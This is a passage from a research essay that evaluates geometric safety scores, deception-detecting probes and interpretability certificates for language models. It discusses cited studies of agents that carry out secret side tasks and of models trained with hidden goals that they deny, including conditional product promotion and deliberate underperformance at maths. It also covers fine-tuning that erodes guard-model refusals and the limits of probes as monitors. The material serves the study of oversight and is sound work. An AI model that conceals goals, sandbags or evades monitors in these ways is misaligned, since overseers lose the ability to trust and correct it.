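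Their tasks were also much simpler than anything a safety claim would cover. The answers came from short lists whose order the researchers already knew, and they looked only at next-token probabilities. They leave refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to future work. The correlation for weekdays was calculated from 21 distances between seven averages, and an average can hide a single prompt whose activations lie far from the curve.

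## Geometric measures of safety tested on language models

Since 2025, several research groups have proposed geometric scores as internal signs of safety or alignment and tested them on openly available language models. No proof links these scores to behaviour, so the evidence for each one is experimental.

### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, proposed the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how cleanly a model's activations for safe and unsafe text fall into two clusters. It combines two older clustering scores. Take $n$ points in $k$ clusters. Let $W$ be the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its own cluster, and $D$ the smallest distance between two cluster centres. Let $B$ be the sum, over all points, of the squared distance from the point's cluster centre to the centre of the whole data set. The Xie-Beni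 index (XBI) and the Calinski-Harabasz index (CHI) are

$$\text{XBI} = \frac{W}{n D^2}, \qquad \text{CHI} = \frac{B}{W} \cdot \frac{n-k}{k-1}$$

Tight, well-separated clusters have a low XBI and a high CHI. The AQI is then

$$\text{AQI} = \frac{\lambda}{\text{XBI}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CHI}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. Suppose each activation is a single number, with safe prompts at 0 and 2 and unsafe ones at 10 and 12. The centres are 1 and 11, so $W = 4$, $D = 10$ and $B = 4 \times 25 = 100$. This gives an XBI of 0.01, a CHI of 50 and an AQI of 75.

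The paper presents the two scores as complementary, one for local compactness and the other for global separation. But for two clusters of equal size, $B = nD^2/4$, and therefore

$$\text{CHI} = \frac{n-2}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{\text{XBI}}$$

In that case both scores contain the same information, and combining them adds nothing.

The team's dataset, LITMUS, has 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts. The safe ones come from an exam benchmark and include "Who discovered penicillin?". The unsafe ones come from collections of harmful requests and hate speech and include "How can I launder money without detection?". The two groups differ in topic and style as well as safety, so a model could separate them well without any tendency to refuse. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that wording or topic could produce spurious clusters. They also combine activations from many layers using weights trained to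 push safe and unsafe text apart, which may account for some of the separation.

They compared AQI with two behavioural scores, G-Eval and a judge score, in four conditions. G-Eval uses GPT-4 to rate replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the judge score comes from language models that compare replies. All the tested models derive from Llama-2-Chat 7B, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

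| Condition | AQI | G-Eval | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferred and rejected replies (DPO) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned without safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| The DPO model on adversarial prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

AQI falls as both behavioural scores fall. The correlation covers four conditions but only three models, because the last row reuses the first model.

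Another experiment in the paper shows that a high AQI is not sufficient for a high G-Eval score. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model pick its words more randomly. When the team raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, the DPO model's G-Eval score fell from 0.82 to 0.42, while its AQI fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The team counts this stability as an advantage, because AQI doesn't depend on sampling noise. But users receive sampled replies, and at temperature 1.0 those replies scored no better on G-Eval than the same model's replies to adversarial prompts, where its AQI was much lower, at 0.40.

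Further training on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations, lowered AQI from 0.85 to 0.68 but left G-Eval almost unchanged, at 0.82 instead of 0.83. Borah and colleagues conclude that AQI detects a loss of alignment before the outputs get worse. That may be right, but they compare only two checkpoints and did not observe the outputs getting noticeably worse. If the behavioural scores are accurate, the model behaves as well as before despite its lower AQI. If agreement with behavioural scores counts as support for AQI, and disagreement counts as proof that those scores missed something, no result could count against AQI. A third measure, such as how both checkpoints respond to a later attack, could settle whether AQI or G-Eval was right.

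### From traces of alignment to alignment

Borah and colleagues assume that "If alignment is real, it should leave structural traces", which makes the traces a necessary condition for alignment. Certifying a model as aligned by its traces would require the converse, that a model with such traces is aligned. They later move towards the converse by treating separation as the ground truth for alignment, but they don't argue for the converse.

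The premise that a safe model must internally separate harmful from harmless requests needs qualifying. A model that refuses every request is harmless without any such separation, and a useful model's readout may be able to tell the requests apart even if their representations don't form tight clusters.

The converse fails in measurements by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Skin-Deep*. They projected activations for harmful and benign prompts onto a single direction fitted on other prompts, then divided the gap between the two group averages by the pooled standard deviation. They also measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

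| Model | Separation | Probe accuracy | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.23 | 93.7% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.97 | 95.9% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 92.6% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.71 | 90.4% | 4% |

Llama had the largest separation but refused only 14% of the requests, while Gemma had a smaller one and refused nearly all of them. Refusal rates depend on how researchers format prompts and judge replies, but a difference this large makes it unlikely that separation is sufficient for refusal.

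Other scores rest on similar premises. *N-GLARE* (2025) also reports a positive correlation between a model's tendency to refuse and the separation between refusals and jailbreaks in its activations. *AlignMerge* (2025) uses AQI as a constraint when combining several models into one, and describes the link between alignment and geometry as a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong, the constraint could preserve the score without preserving safe behaviour.

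In *Scaling-law and Preference Integration in Neural Alignment Layers*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) score how strongly alignment training changes a model's last ten or so layers. They rank five aligned models by this score but say the ranking does not reflect overall safety. Part of the score is those layers' share of the training gradient, which is taken from the training logs. Two training runs could therefore end with identical weights, and so identical behaviour, but different scores.

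### Three guard models after fine-tuning

A guard model is a classifier that screens requests before they reach another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B and the open model WildGuard on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving the activations along 32 directions chosen to capture the difference between harmful and benign prompts.

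Their three main measures work as follows:

- **Drift** is the average distance that activations move from their original positions, counting only movement within the 32 directions.
- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares how two models arrange the same inputs. It builds a similarity matrix for each model from activations with their mean subtracted, then takes the cosine similarity of the two matrices. A value of 1 means that the arrangements match up to overall scale.
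- **The Fisher score** measures class separation. It is the distance between the average harmful and average benign activation, divided by the sum of the two groups' spreads.

Reversing the sign of every activation would produce a large drift, but CKA would be 1 and the Fisher score would not change.

| Guard model | Version | Drift | CKA | Fisher score | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
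| Granite Guardian | Original | 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 85% |
| | Fine-tuned | 48.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| | With penalty | 30.44 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 75% |
| LlamaGuard | Original | 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 5% |
| | Fine-tuned | 45.99 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 15% |
| | With penalty | 38.00 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 25% |
| WildGuard | Original | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 35% |
| | Fine-tuned | 17.21 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 5% |
| | With penalty | 17.17 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 20% |

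With the penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate recovered to 75%, even though its activations still ended up far from their original positions (a drift of 30.44). Low drift was therefore not necessary for keeping most of the behaviour. It wasn't sufficient either, because WildGuard had the lowest drift of the three models after ordinary fine-tuning, but its refusal rate still fell from 35% to 5%. Any drift limit high enough to include the penalised Granite Guardian would also include the fine-tuned WildGuard.

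A distance of 17 in one model may not be comparable to a distance of 30 in another. If we divide each drift by the original distance between the model's harmful and benign averages, WildGuard still moved less (1.6 against 2.5). But the cosine similarity between old and new activations was 0.30 for the fine-tuned WildGuard and 0.58 for the penalised Granite Guardian, so by that measure WildGuard moved more.

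*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by following the same model over time. The researchers trained it on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its activations could move. Between steps 120 and 480, activation drift stayed at about 35 while the share of harmful replies rose from 12% to 59%. In a similar test on the weights, the distance from the original model fell from 0.90 to 0.88 while the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%. Ordinary training on harmless tasks moved both the weights and the activations further. Low drift is therefore not sufficient for safe behaviour when someone is training the model to misbehave.

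Lu and colleagues propose a narrower constraint that keeps the final hidden state for a few harmful prompts close to its original value. With frozen output weights, an exact match would fix the next token for those prompts but guarantee nothing about others. In experiments with eight such prompts, however, the average share of harmful replies on other prompts was 5.7%, compared with 70.7% after fine-tuning without a defence.

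### Relational geometry or displacement

Because drift failed to predict behaviour, Hossain and colleagues argue that relations between activations are a better predictor than displacement. In their best example, Granite Guardian, refusal recovered and CKA recovered to 0.98, although the activations remained displaced. They recommend monitoring CKA and the Fisher score during fine-tuning.

The results for the other two models don't support this well. WildGuard's Fisher score rose from 0.97 to 1.01 while its refusal rate collapsed. CKA was 0.83 for both LlamaGuard and WildGuard after fine-tuning, though the refusal rate had risen in LlamaGuard and fallen in WildGuard.

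The paper gives two inconsistent explanations for WildGuard. The first is that the classes stayed separated and the damage occurred in the later decision step, much as flipping the sign of a readout reverses a network's decisions. The second is that the separation eroded, because the distance between the two class averages fell from 11.03 to 7.94. The Fisher score still rose because the combined spread fell slightly faster, from about 11.4 to about 7.9.

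We can also compare the measures by direction alone. Each model changed twice, from the original to the fine-tuned version and then to the penalised one, making six changes in all. If less drift should mean more refusal, drift matched the direction of the change in refusal in five of the six. The distance between class averages also matched in five, the Fisher score in four, and CKA in four with one tie. This comparison ignores the size of each change, where CKA did well on Granite Guardian, but it gives no reason to prefer CKA or the Fisher score to drift.

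The behavioural measurements are too coarse to settle the question. Each refusal rate comes from 20 prompts scored by keywords, so WildGuard's improvement from 5% to 20% is a change from one prompt to four. LlamaGuard normally replies with a label such as "unsafe", and the keyword test classed 90% of the unmodified model's replies as ambiguous, so it probably missed many correct answers. In a larger test of WildGuard, with LlamaGuard as the judge, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the original model, 17.1% after fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty. The penalised version therefore did better than the original on this test but worse on the refusal count.

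Granite Guardian's collapse also needs a repeat run. After fine-tuning, CKA, the Fisher score, the distance between classes and the cosine similarity to the original were all 0.00. All-zero activations would typically produce these values, so the collapse may be due to a numerical fault.

The team seems to have chosen the better measure after seeing the results. The paper's stated problem is how to fine-tune a model while minimising drift, and the penalty acts on drift. The preference for CKA and the Fisher score appears only after drift has failed. The team reported six geometric measures on three models, so at least one was likely to look good by chance. A fair test would set the measure and a pass mark in advance and apply both to new models.

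### Predictions for new models

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *RAS*. For each of three model families, they computed what they call a refusal direction by subtracting the official model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. A variant's score depends on how closely its activations on harmful prompts align with this direction. They calibrated the score on five to seven variants per family whose behaviour they had already measured, then scored 18 others without changing the calibration.

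The score had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that these variants did not help with, and it ranked 127 of 153 pairs correctly. This is good evidence of a correlation on unseen models. Within the Gemma family, however, the confidence interval for the rank correlation ran from 0 to 1 because there were only six variants.

The calibration data contained counterexamples to treating alignment with the refusal direction as either sufficient or necessary for safe behaviour. Lexi-Uncensored-V2, a Llama variant, had positive alignment with that direction but helped with 93.9% of harmful requests. One Gemma variant aligned less well than the official model yet helped with fewer harmful requests, 7.6% compared with 23%. The scale also gives every official model the same score, about 97.7 out of 100 by its formula, including the Gemma model that helped with 23%. Huang and colleagues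 warn against reading the score as a probability of safety and recommend using it to decide which variants to test first.

*Skin-Deep* attempts the harder task of predicting whether a model that refuses harmful requests now will still refuse them after harmless fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues computed a fragility score for each model before training it. Of the five models that were safe at the start, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score. After fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, it complied with 68% of harmful requests on average over three runs, while the other four complied with all of them. If the score were unrelated to fragility, the most resistant of five models would still have the lowest score by chance one time in five. Gemma also complied with every harmful request after fine-tuning on some smaller numbers of examples. The team describes the result as an association, "not a calibrated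 forecast".

Some of the 18 variants in the *RAS* test were made by deliberately weakening the model's refusal representations, which is close to what the score measures. Unlike Lu and colleagues' test of drift, neither test included a model trained to keep a good score while losing its refusals.

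## What follows when a probe finds nothing

Suppose developers train a probe to detect deception and run it on a new model, and every reading stays below the threshold they chose. The conclusions they can draw depend on the probe's two error rates. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that the probe fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. A case can be a whole model, a conversation or one step of an agent's work, as long as both rates use the same unit.

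If a probe has a miss rate of zero, it flags every unsafe case, so a pass is sufficient for safety. A pass is necessary for safety if a probe's false-alarm rate is zero, because every safe case then passes and any flagged case is unsafe.

A probe can bring its miss rate to zero by flagging everything, or its false-alarm rate to zero by flagging nothing. But no threshold brings both to zero when the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap. If safe cases score between 0 and 6 and unsafe ones between 4 and 10, a threshold just below 4 catches every unsafe case but also flags the safe ones that score from 4 to 6. Raising the threshold to just above 6 clears every safe case but misses the unsafe ones in that range.

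### What a probe cannot separate

Mahran proves a result about probes, Corollary 16, that works like the lemma about agents that can't tell two inputs apart. Let $h(s)$ be the model's representation of a case $s$, and $p$ the probe's reading of it. Then

$$p(h(s_1)) \ne p(h(s_2)) \ \Rightarrow\ h(s_1) \ne h(s_2)$$

because a probe can't return two readings for one vector. The reverse fails whenever the probe gives the same reading to two different representations that the model can produce. If the readings are equal, the model may or may not distinguish the two cases.

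For example, suppose a model's representation is $(3, 1)$ when it tells the truth and $(3, 9)$ when it lies. A probe that reads only the first number returns 3 both times and finds no difference, but a probe that reads the second number returns 1 for the truth and 9 for the lie.

Real probes discard much more information than that. A linear probe on the 768 activations of the smallest GPT-2 model returns one number, so the activations can move in 767 independent directions without changing that number. According to Mahran, a probe can establish that a distinction is absent only if it preserves all the information in the representation. A probe with only two possible outputs could meet that condition only for a model with at most two representations.

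The half of the corollary that does hold is weaker than it looks, because two different prompts almost never have exactly the same last-token representation, so a model separates almost any two prompts. Developers want to know whether the model is deceiving someone, but a probe might instead pick up a difference in topic or wording, or one that the later layers ignore. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, classes ordinary probing as a low-confidence method because it finds correlations and doesn't test whether the model uses the concept.

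### From a pass to a probability

No real probe is known to have a miss rate of zero, so a pass can change the probability that a model is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous (a prior of 10%) and a probe has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it passes 855 of the 900 safe models. The number of dangerous models it passes depends on its miss rate.

| Miss rate | Dangerous models passed | Safe models passed | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a flag |
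|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% | 68% |
| 26% | 26 | 855 | 3.0% | 62% |
| 60% | 60 | 855 | 6.6% | 47% |

The general rule is simplest in odds, the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety. For a miss rate $m$ and a false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m}{1-f}$$

With $m = 0.26$ and $f = 0.05$, a pass divides the odds of danger by about 3.7, whatever they were before. Someone who started with a 50% probability of danger should end at about 21%, and someone who started at 1% should end at about 0.3%. People who disagree about the prior will therefore still disagree after a pass.

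The false-alarm rate has little effect on the chance of danger after a pass. In the middle row, raising the rate from 5% to 20% moves that chance only from 3.0% to 3.5%. But the same change cuts the chance of danger after a flag from 62% to 29%, so the rate matters a great deal to developers who investigate every flag.

If the miss rate equals $1-f$, here 95%, the fraction is 1. The probe is then as likely to pass a dangerous model as a safe one, so a pass gives no information about whether the model is dangerous.

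### Ten out of ten

The 26% in the table is what a perfect record on a small test supports. Suppose researchers build ten models that they know to be deceptive, and the probe catches all ten. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the ten are independent, the chance of that happening is $(1-m)^{10}$. The largest miss rate for which a perfect record is still at least 5% likely is

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

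If a probe detects all ten of its test cases, its miss rate is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but ten cases are too few to establish that. If the probe missed one of the ten, the bound would be 39%.

If a probe misses none of 59 test models, its miss rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 test models with no misses. No finite number lowers it to zero, so when new cases can always turn up, testing alone can't make passing the probe a sufficient condition for safety.

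The calculation also assumes that future dangerous models resemble the test models, as if someone had drawn both at random from the same pool. Ten models that one team made with one recipe are closer to a single example repeated ten times. Suppose half of all future dangerous models are of a new kind that the probe never flags, and that it misses 20% of the rest, which a perfect record on the ten allows. The overall miss rate is then

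$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

which is the last row of the table. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that probes detected two models with near-identical harmful behaviour at very different rates.

Running the probe more often helps less if its misses share a cause. If it misses each harmful step 26% of the time and the misses are independent, it misses three in a row less than 2% of the time. But if it misses the first step because it doesn't respond to that kind of deception, it will probably miss the other two as well.

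### Probes trained on 163,000 transcripts

The strongest recent evidence in favour of probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. The paper avoids the question of what counts as deception by targeting only knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. A model could therefore pass even a perfect probe of this kind and still mislead people with true statements.

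The team's dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. The team made about three quarters of them by taking conversations from existing datasets and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply. Most of the others come from games that involve deceiving other players, or from prompts that push a model to lie. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on which model produced the text. The team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

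They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The simplest was a set of linear probes, one per layer, whose scores they averaged. The most elaborate was a small transformer that processes activations across layers and tokens together. To score a transcript, they usually appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", answered it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and took the difference between the probe's two scores. This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises or lowers both scores.

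#### Agents with a secret task

The main test uses two collections of simulated computer work, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. An agent gets an ordinary task, and in some runs it also gets instructions for a secret second task that the user never asked for. The probe has to distinguish the steps the agent takes after starting the secret task from all other steps.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful step scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing would score 50%. They compare against black-box monitors, which are language models that read what the agent did without access to its activations.

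| | Best probe | Best black-box monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The gap is wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the large open model Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model. The probes also need far less additional computation, since the agent has already computed most of what they use.

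This is an impressive result, but the comparison favours the probes in two ways. The text monitors weren't given the agent's written reasoning, which the most powerful black-box monitors use, and the strongest commercial models did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. Showing that probes beat every text monitor would require a test without those handicaps.

The agents had also received instructions to misbehave. The probe reads activations computed from the model's whole context, including those instructions, whereas an agent whose bad goal came from training would have no such instructions in its context. The test counts steps before the agent started the secret task as innocent, so the probe can't have done well just by detecting the instructions. However, the instructions may still have made the misbehaviour easier to detect.

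False alarms are a practical problem too. The team set each threshold using the innocent steps of the same test, so the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold elsewhere. Even if it does, an honest agent will set off one false alarm per 100 steps on average. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives may be a challenge in real deployments.

#### Lies that the text does not reveal

When a probe finds nothing, the more important question is whether it can detect kinds of deception that were absent from its training. The team tested it on three such kinds, where the transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether the model is lying.

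| What the model said | How the team judged whether it was lying | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A changed exam answer after a hint | Without the hint, it gave the same answer ten times out of ten | Near 100% for Qwen models from 9 billion parameters up |
| An answer to a politically sensitive question about China | A judge model from another country scored the answer | At least 98%, except on the smallest model |
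| A denial that it had a particular hidden goal | Researchers had trained a goal into it | 90.4% to 99.7% on five models; 83%, 81% and 63% on three |

The figures for exam answers are for the transformer probe. All three tests use clear cases. For the political questions, the team kept only answers that the judge scored as almost certainly false or almost certainly true. For the hidden goals, they kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, and hid that reasoning from the probe. This filtering makes the labels more trustworthy, but it excludes lies that leave no sign in the reasoning, which developers would most want a probe to catch.

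A much simpler method did about as well on hidden goals. The team asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it assigned to an admission and a denial. Across the eight models, the median AUROC for this method was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the transformer probe.

Seven of the eight models came from earlier research by Cooney, Africa and Irving, who had found probes ineffective on them. A probe trained on more varied data detected most of the lies, so the earlier failures were at least partly due to the probes, which is an example of Corollary 16. The corollary probably applies to the new probes too, because their scores on SHADE-Arena were still improving when the training data ran out.

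#### The same goal under another persona

The eighth model is the most informative. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. It was meant to behave like the original model for free users, and it denies having such a goal under both prompts.

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. Using these figures in the rule for odds, with a 10% prior that a denial conceals a goal, gives

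| System prompt | Miss rate | Chance of a concealed goal after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customer | 6% | 0.7% |
| Free user | 98% | 10% |

In the second row, the probe flags true and false denials equally often, so the absence of a flag is not evidence that a denial is true. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would learn nothing from a pass, and could not tell this from the readings.

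Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, the denial was not a knowing falsehood, and the probe was correct not to flag it as a lie. But the weights still contain the goal, and the model will act on it with the next enterprise customer. Concluding from the probe's result that the model has no hidden goal requires assuming that a model with such a goal would be lying whenever it denied having one, and that assumption fails here.

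They suggest that the model with the lowest score, which secretly underperforms at maths, might also not believe that it has this goal until something reminds it. AUROC rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. That supports the explanation, but a probe that works only after someone has found an example of the behaviour isn't much help in finding the first one.

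The team concludes that developers should monitor potentially risky models with probes, but should not rely on probes for ambitious audits before deployment until researchers understand personas better. That seems right, because a monitor that catches many harmful steps with little compute is worth having even if finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Whether interpretability can show that deception is absent

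Some hope that a probe can show a model is honest by finding no sign of deception. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could behave perfectly in every test, but faking its internal computation looks much harder. By this argument, anyone who wants to be sure that a model is honest has to look inside it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post written in a personal capacity, he calls it an "isolated demand for rigor" because interpretability doesn't meet the standard being applied to tests of behaviour either. Networks store many features in overlapping directions, and the tools for separating them make errors. He also thinks that proving the absence of deception would be extremely hard, because researchers can't easily tell whether they have missed it. He expects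 neither approach to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems without a breakthrough, though he allows that large numbers of AI researchers might produce one.

Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If we read that as a miss rate of 0.1%, a probe would need a perfect record on 2,995 independent test models to support that rate with 95% confidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on eight models with hidden goals, and its record was not perfect.

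Nanda still recommends interpretability as one layer in a set of imperfect defences, and adding layers helps if they fail on different cases. Suppose two checks each have a miss rate of 26% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, passing both reduces a 10% chance of danger to 0.8%. If they always err on the same cases, the second check adds nothing, and the chance stays at the 3% left after the first. Mahran proves a similar point: adding a monitor to a group increases what the group can tell apart only if the new monitor separates two cases that none of the others does. So whether a probe and a text monitor miss the same deceptions may matter more than which of them scores a point higher.

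In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", a simple technique that he says works. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. These views are compatible because a probe can provide good evidence without providing certainty.

The Google DeepMind plan of April 2025 takes much the same position, but it isn't independent support, because Nanda is a core contributor. Shah and colleagues sort uses of interpretability by how much confidence each needs. Low confidence is enough for a search for failures, or for a fast monitor that passes suspicious cases to a slower, better one. An evaluation that a deployment decision relies heavily on needs high confidence, which interpretability "currently seems very far" from providing.

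They also consider the most direct way to prove absence, which is to break a model's activations down into a complete list of features and check that none is dangerous. They call this exciting but probably unachievable with current techniques. Current lists leave part of the activations unexplained, and that part could contain a dangerous feature. The labels researchers give features may also be wrong or incomplete.

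*Telling FIBS* came out eighteen months later and strengthens the case for using probes as monitors that need little compute. Given what happened with the free-tier persona, it barely changes the assessment of uses that require high confidence.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to the stronger sceptical claim that interpretability would fail to improve safety in almost any plausible future. It addresses three arguments, the first of which is that cryptography allows a network to hide deception so well that no feasible method could find it. The post accepts this but argues that ordinary training would not produce such a network. Similarly, engineers verify important real programs even though nobody can verify arbitrary ones.

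The second argument is that understanding every part of a large model would take too much work. The reply is that this may not be necessary. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel, and deception may likewise be a large-scale behaviour that researchers can detect without understanding every neuron. If only a few such behaviours are active at each token, checking them all could take little work.

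The third is that progress is too slow. The post treats this one most sympathetically, and grants that very advanced AI will probably arrive before even rough tools for tracking deception. It compares the field to physics in the early twentieth century, when researchers had many new ways to probe atoms but didn't yet know which of their findings were fundamental.

These replies are compatible with Nanda's view. Their author considers none of the optimistic scenarios more than 50% likely and claims only that they are plausible enough to justify some research. One can accept that and still think interpretability will help but won't deliver 99.9% reliability. Corollary 16 limits what a given probe can show but leaves open whether a better one exists, so it doesn't prove the sceptics right either.

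The disagreement is about what deception looks like inside a trained model. If it is a distinct, large-scale behaviour, as the reply to the second argument supposes, a good enough check could learn to recognise it and might have a very low miss rate. Shah and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it is distinct, which is that an advanced chatbot probably has many concepts about how its actions affect users and what users believe, most of them harmless or useful. A teacher who simplifies an explanation and a fraudster who distorts the truth both keep track of what their listener believes, so a check that looks only for this kind of reasoning would flag both.

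## The assumptions a certificate must state

Suppose a model passes a check that is far better than today's probes. Its developer still needs an argument that leads from the pass to a claim about the deployed system. Take a chatbot for drivers that should refuse to help anyone break into someone else's car. The developer has found a feature labelled "theft" in one of its middle layers, and the check passes if this feature is above a threshold for a stated set of break-in requests. The argument from there to safe deployment has five premises:

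1. Measurement: the instrument measures the property, so a pass means that the model itself represents these requests as theft.
2. Coverage: the property covers every relevant input and path, so no break-in request lies outside the set and no route to the output bypasses the feature.
3. Readout: the later layers and the decoding (the procedure that picks each token) preserve the property, so the chatbot refuses whenever the feature is active.
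4. Harmlessness: the outputs that the specification permits do no harm.
5. Deployment: the weights, numerical precision, tools and prompts in use match those that the developer checked.

If all five are true, the deployed chatbot will not help anyone break into a car. The argument also assumes that nobody selected or trained the model to pass the check. A property that accompanies safe behaviour in ordinary models may not accompany it in models selected or trained to have that property.

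| Premise | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A proven limit on the instrument's error | An input on which the instrument and the model disagree by more than that limit |
| Coverage | A proof over the whole input set and every route to the output | A request outside the set, or a route that bypasses the property |
| Readout | A proof about the later layers and the decoding | An input that has the property but gets a forbidden output |
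| Harmlessness | Expert review, and records of what followed permitted replies | A permitted reply that leads to harm |
| Deployment | Identical weight files, and a check run on the deployed system | A difference between the two systems that changes a relevant output |

A certificate needs fewer premises if its proof covers more of the system. Interval propagation follows a set of inputs through to the outputs, so it proves the readout step instead of assuming it. Compact proofs compute their bounds from the model's own weights, so they don't need a faithful stand-in. But no proof about the network alone can establish the premises about harmlessness or deployment, because both depend on facts outside the network.

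### Measurement

The developer reads the theft feature from a second network trained to stand in for part of the chatbot, not from a unit of the chatbot itself. Ladner and Althoff study two kinds of stand-in. A sparse autoencoder turns the residual stream into a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, and rebuilds the stream from that list. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP sublayer and is trained to reproduce the sublayer's output.

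Their measure of faithfulness is the largest error the stand-in can make. Let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be a set of possible activations at layer $k$. An autoencoder is $\delta$-equivalent to the model on this set if

$$\|h - \text{SAE}_k(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for all } h \in \mathcal{H}_k$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry. If the true activations are $(2.0, -1.0)$ and the autoencoder rebuilds them as $(1.9, -0.7)$, the errors are 0.1 and 0.3, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.3. For a transcoder, the same condition applies to the difference between its output and the MLP's.

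Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in faithful if $\delta$ is "sufficiently small", but they don't specify a threshold. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved a typical $\delta$ below 1. They also found that adversarial inputs moved the model's own residual stream by about that much, so the possible error was as large as some of the changes an auditor would look for.

They then tested whether the features survive when someone rewords a sentence. For each sentence, they listed the 20 most active features before and after the change and computed the overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. They searched for rewordings that made the overlap as low as possible. These are results for the worst layer of each model:

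| Stand-in | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

In GPT-2's worst layer, about two of the 20 features remained after a full rephrasing, and eight or nine remained after one word was replaced with a synonym. Two lists of 20 that share two features have an overlap of 2/38, or about 0.05. The true minimum overlap could be even lower, since a search may miss it.

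Low overlap doesn't prove that the stand-in is unfaithful. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-synonym rewordings, so some of the features may have changed because the model's computation did.

High overlap also does not prove that the stand-in is faithful. Ladner and Althoff's imagined stand-in, whose "safe" features are always active, would have an overlap of 1 even if the model were unsafe. Adding a large constant to the theft feature would have the same effect, and the developer's check would then pass regardless of what the chatbot was computing.

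Training can greatly reduce the gap between the stand-in and the model. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the error region the verifier computes. The certified bound on $\delta$ fell by about 90%, and the autoencoder used 81% fewer active features. Even so, only 2 to 3 of the top 20 features could be proven to stay in the top 20 for every activation in the set.

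That proof starts from the range of values each feature can take. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. Here is the same test for a top two:

| Feature | Range | Others that could reach its lowest value | Certain to stay in the top two? |
|---|---|---|---|
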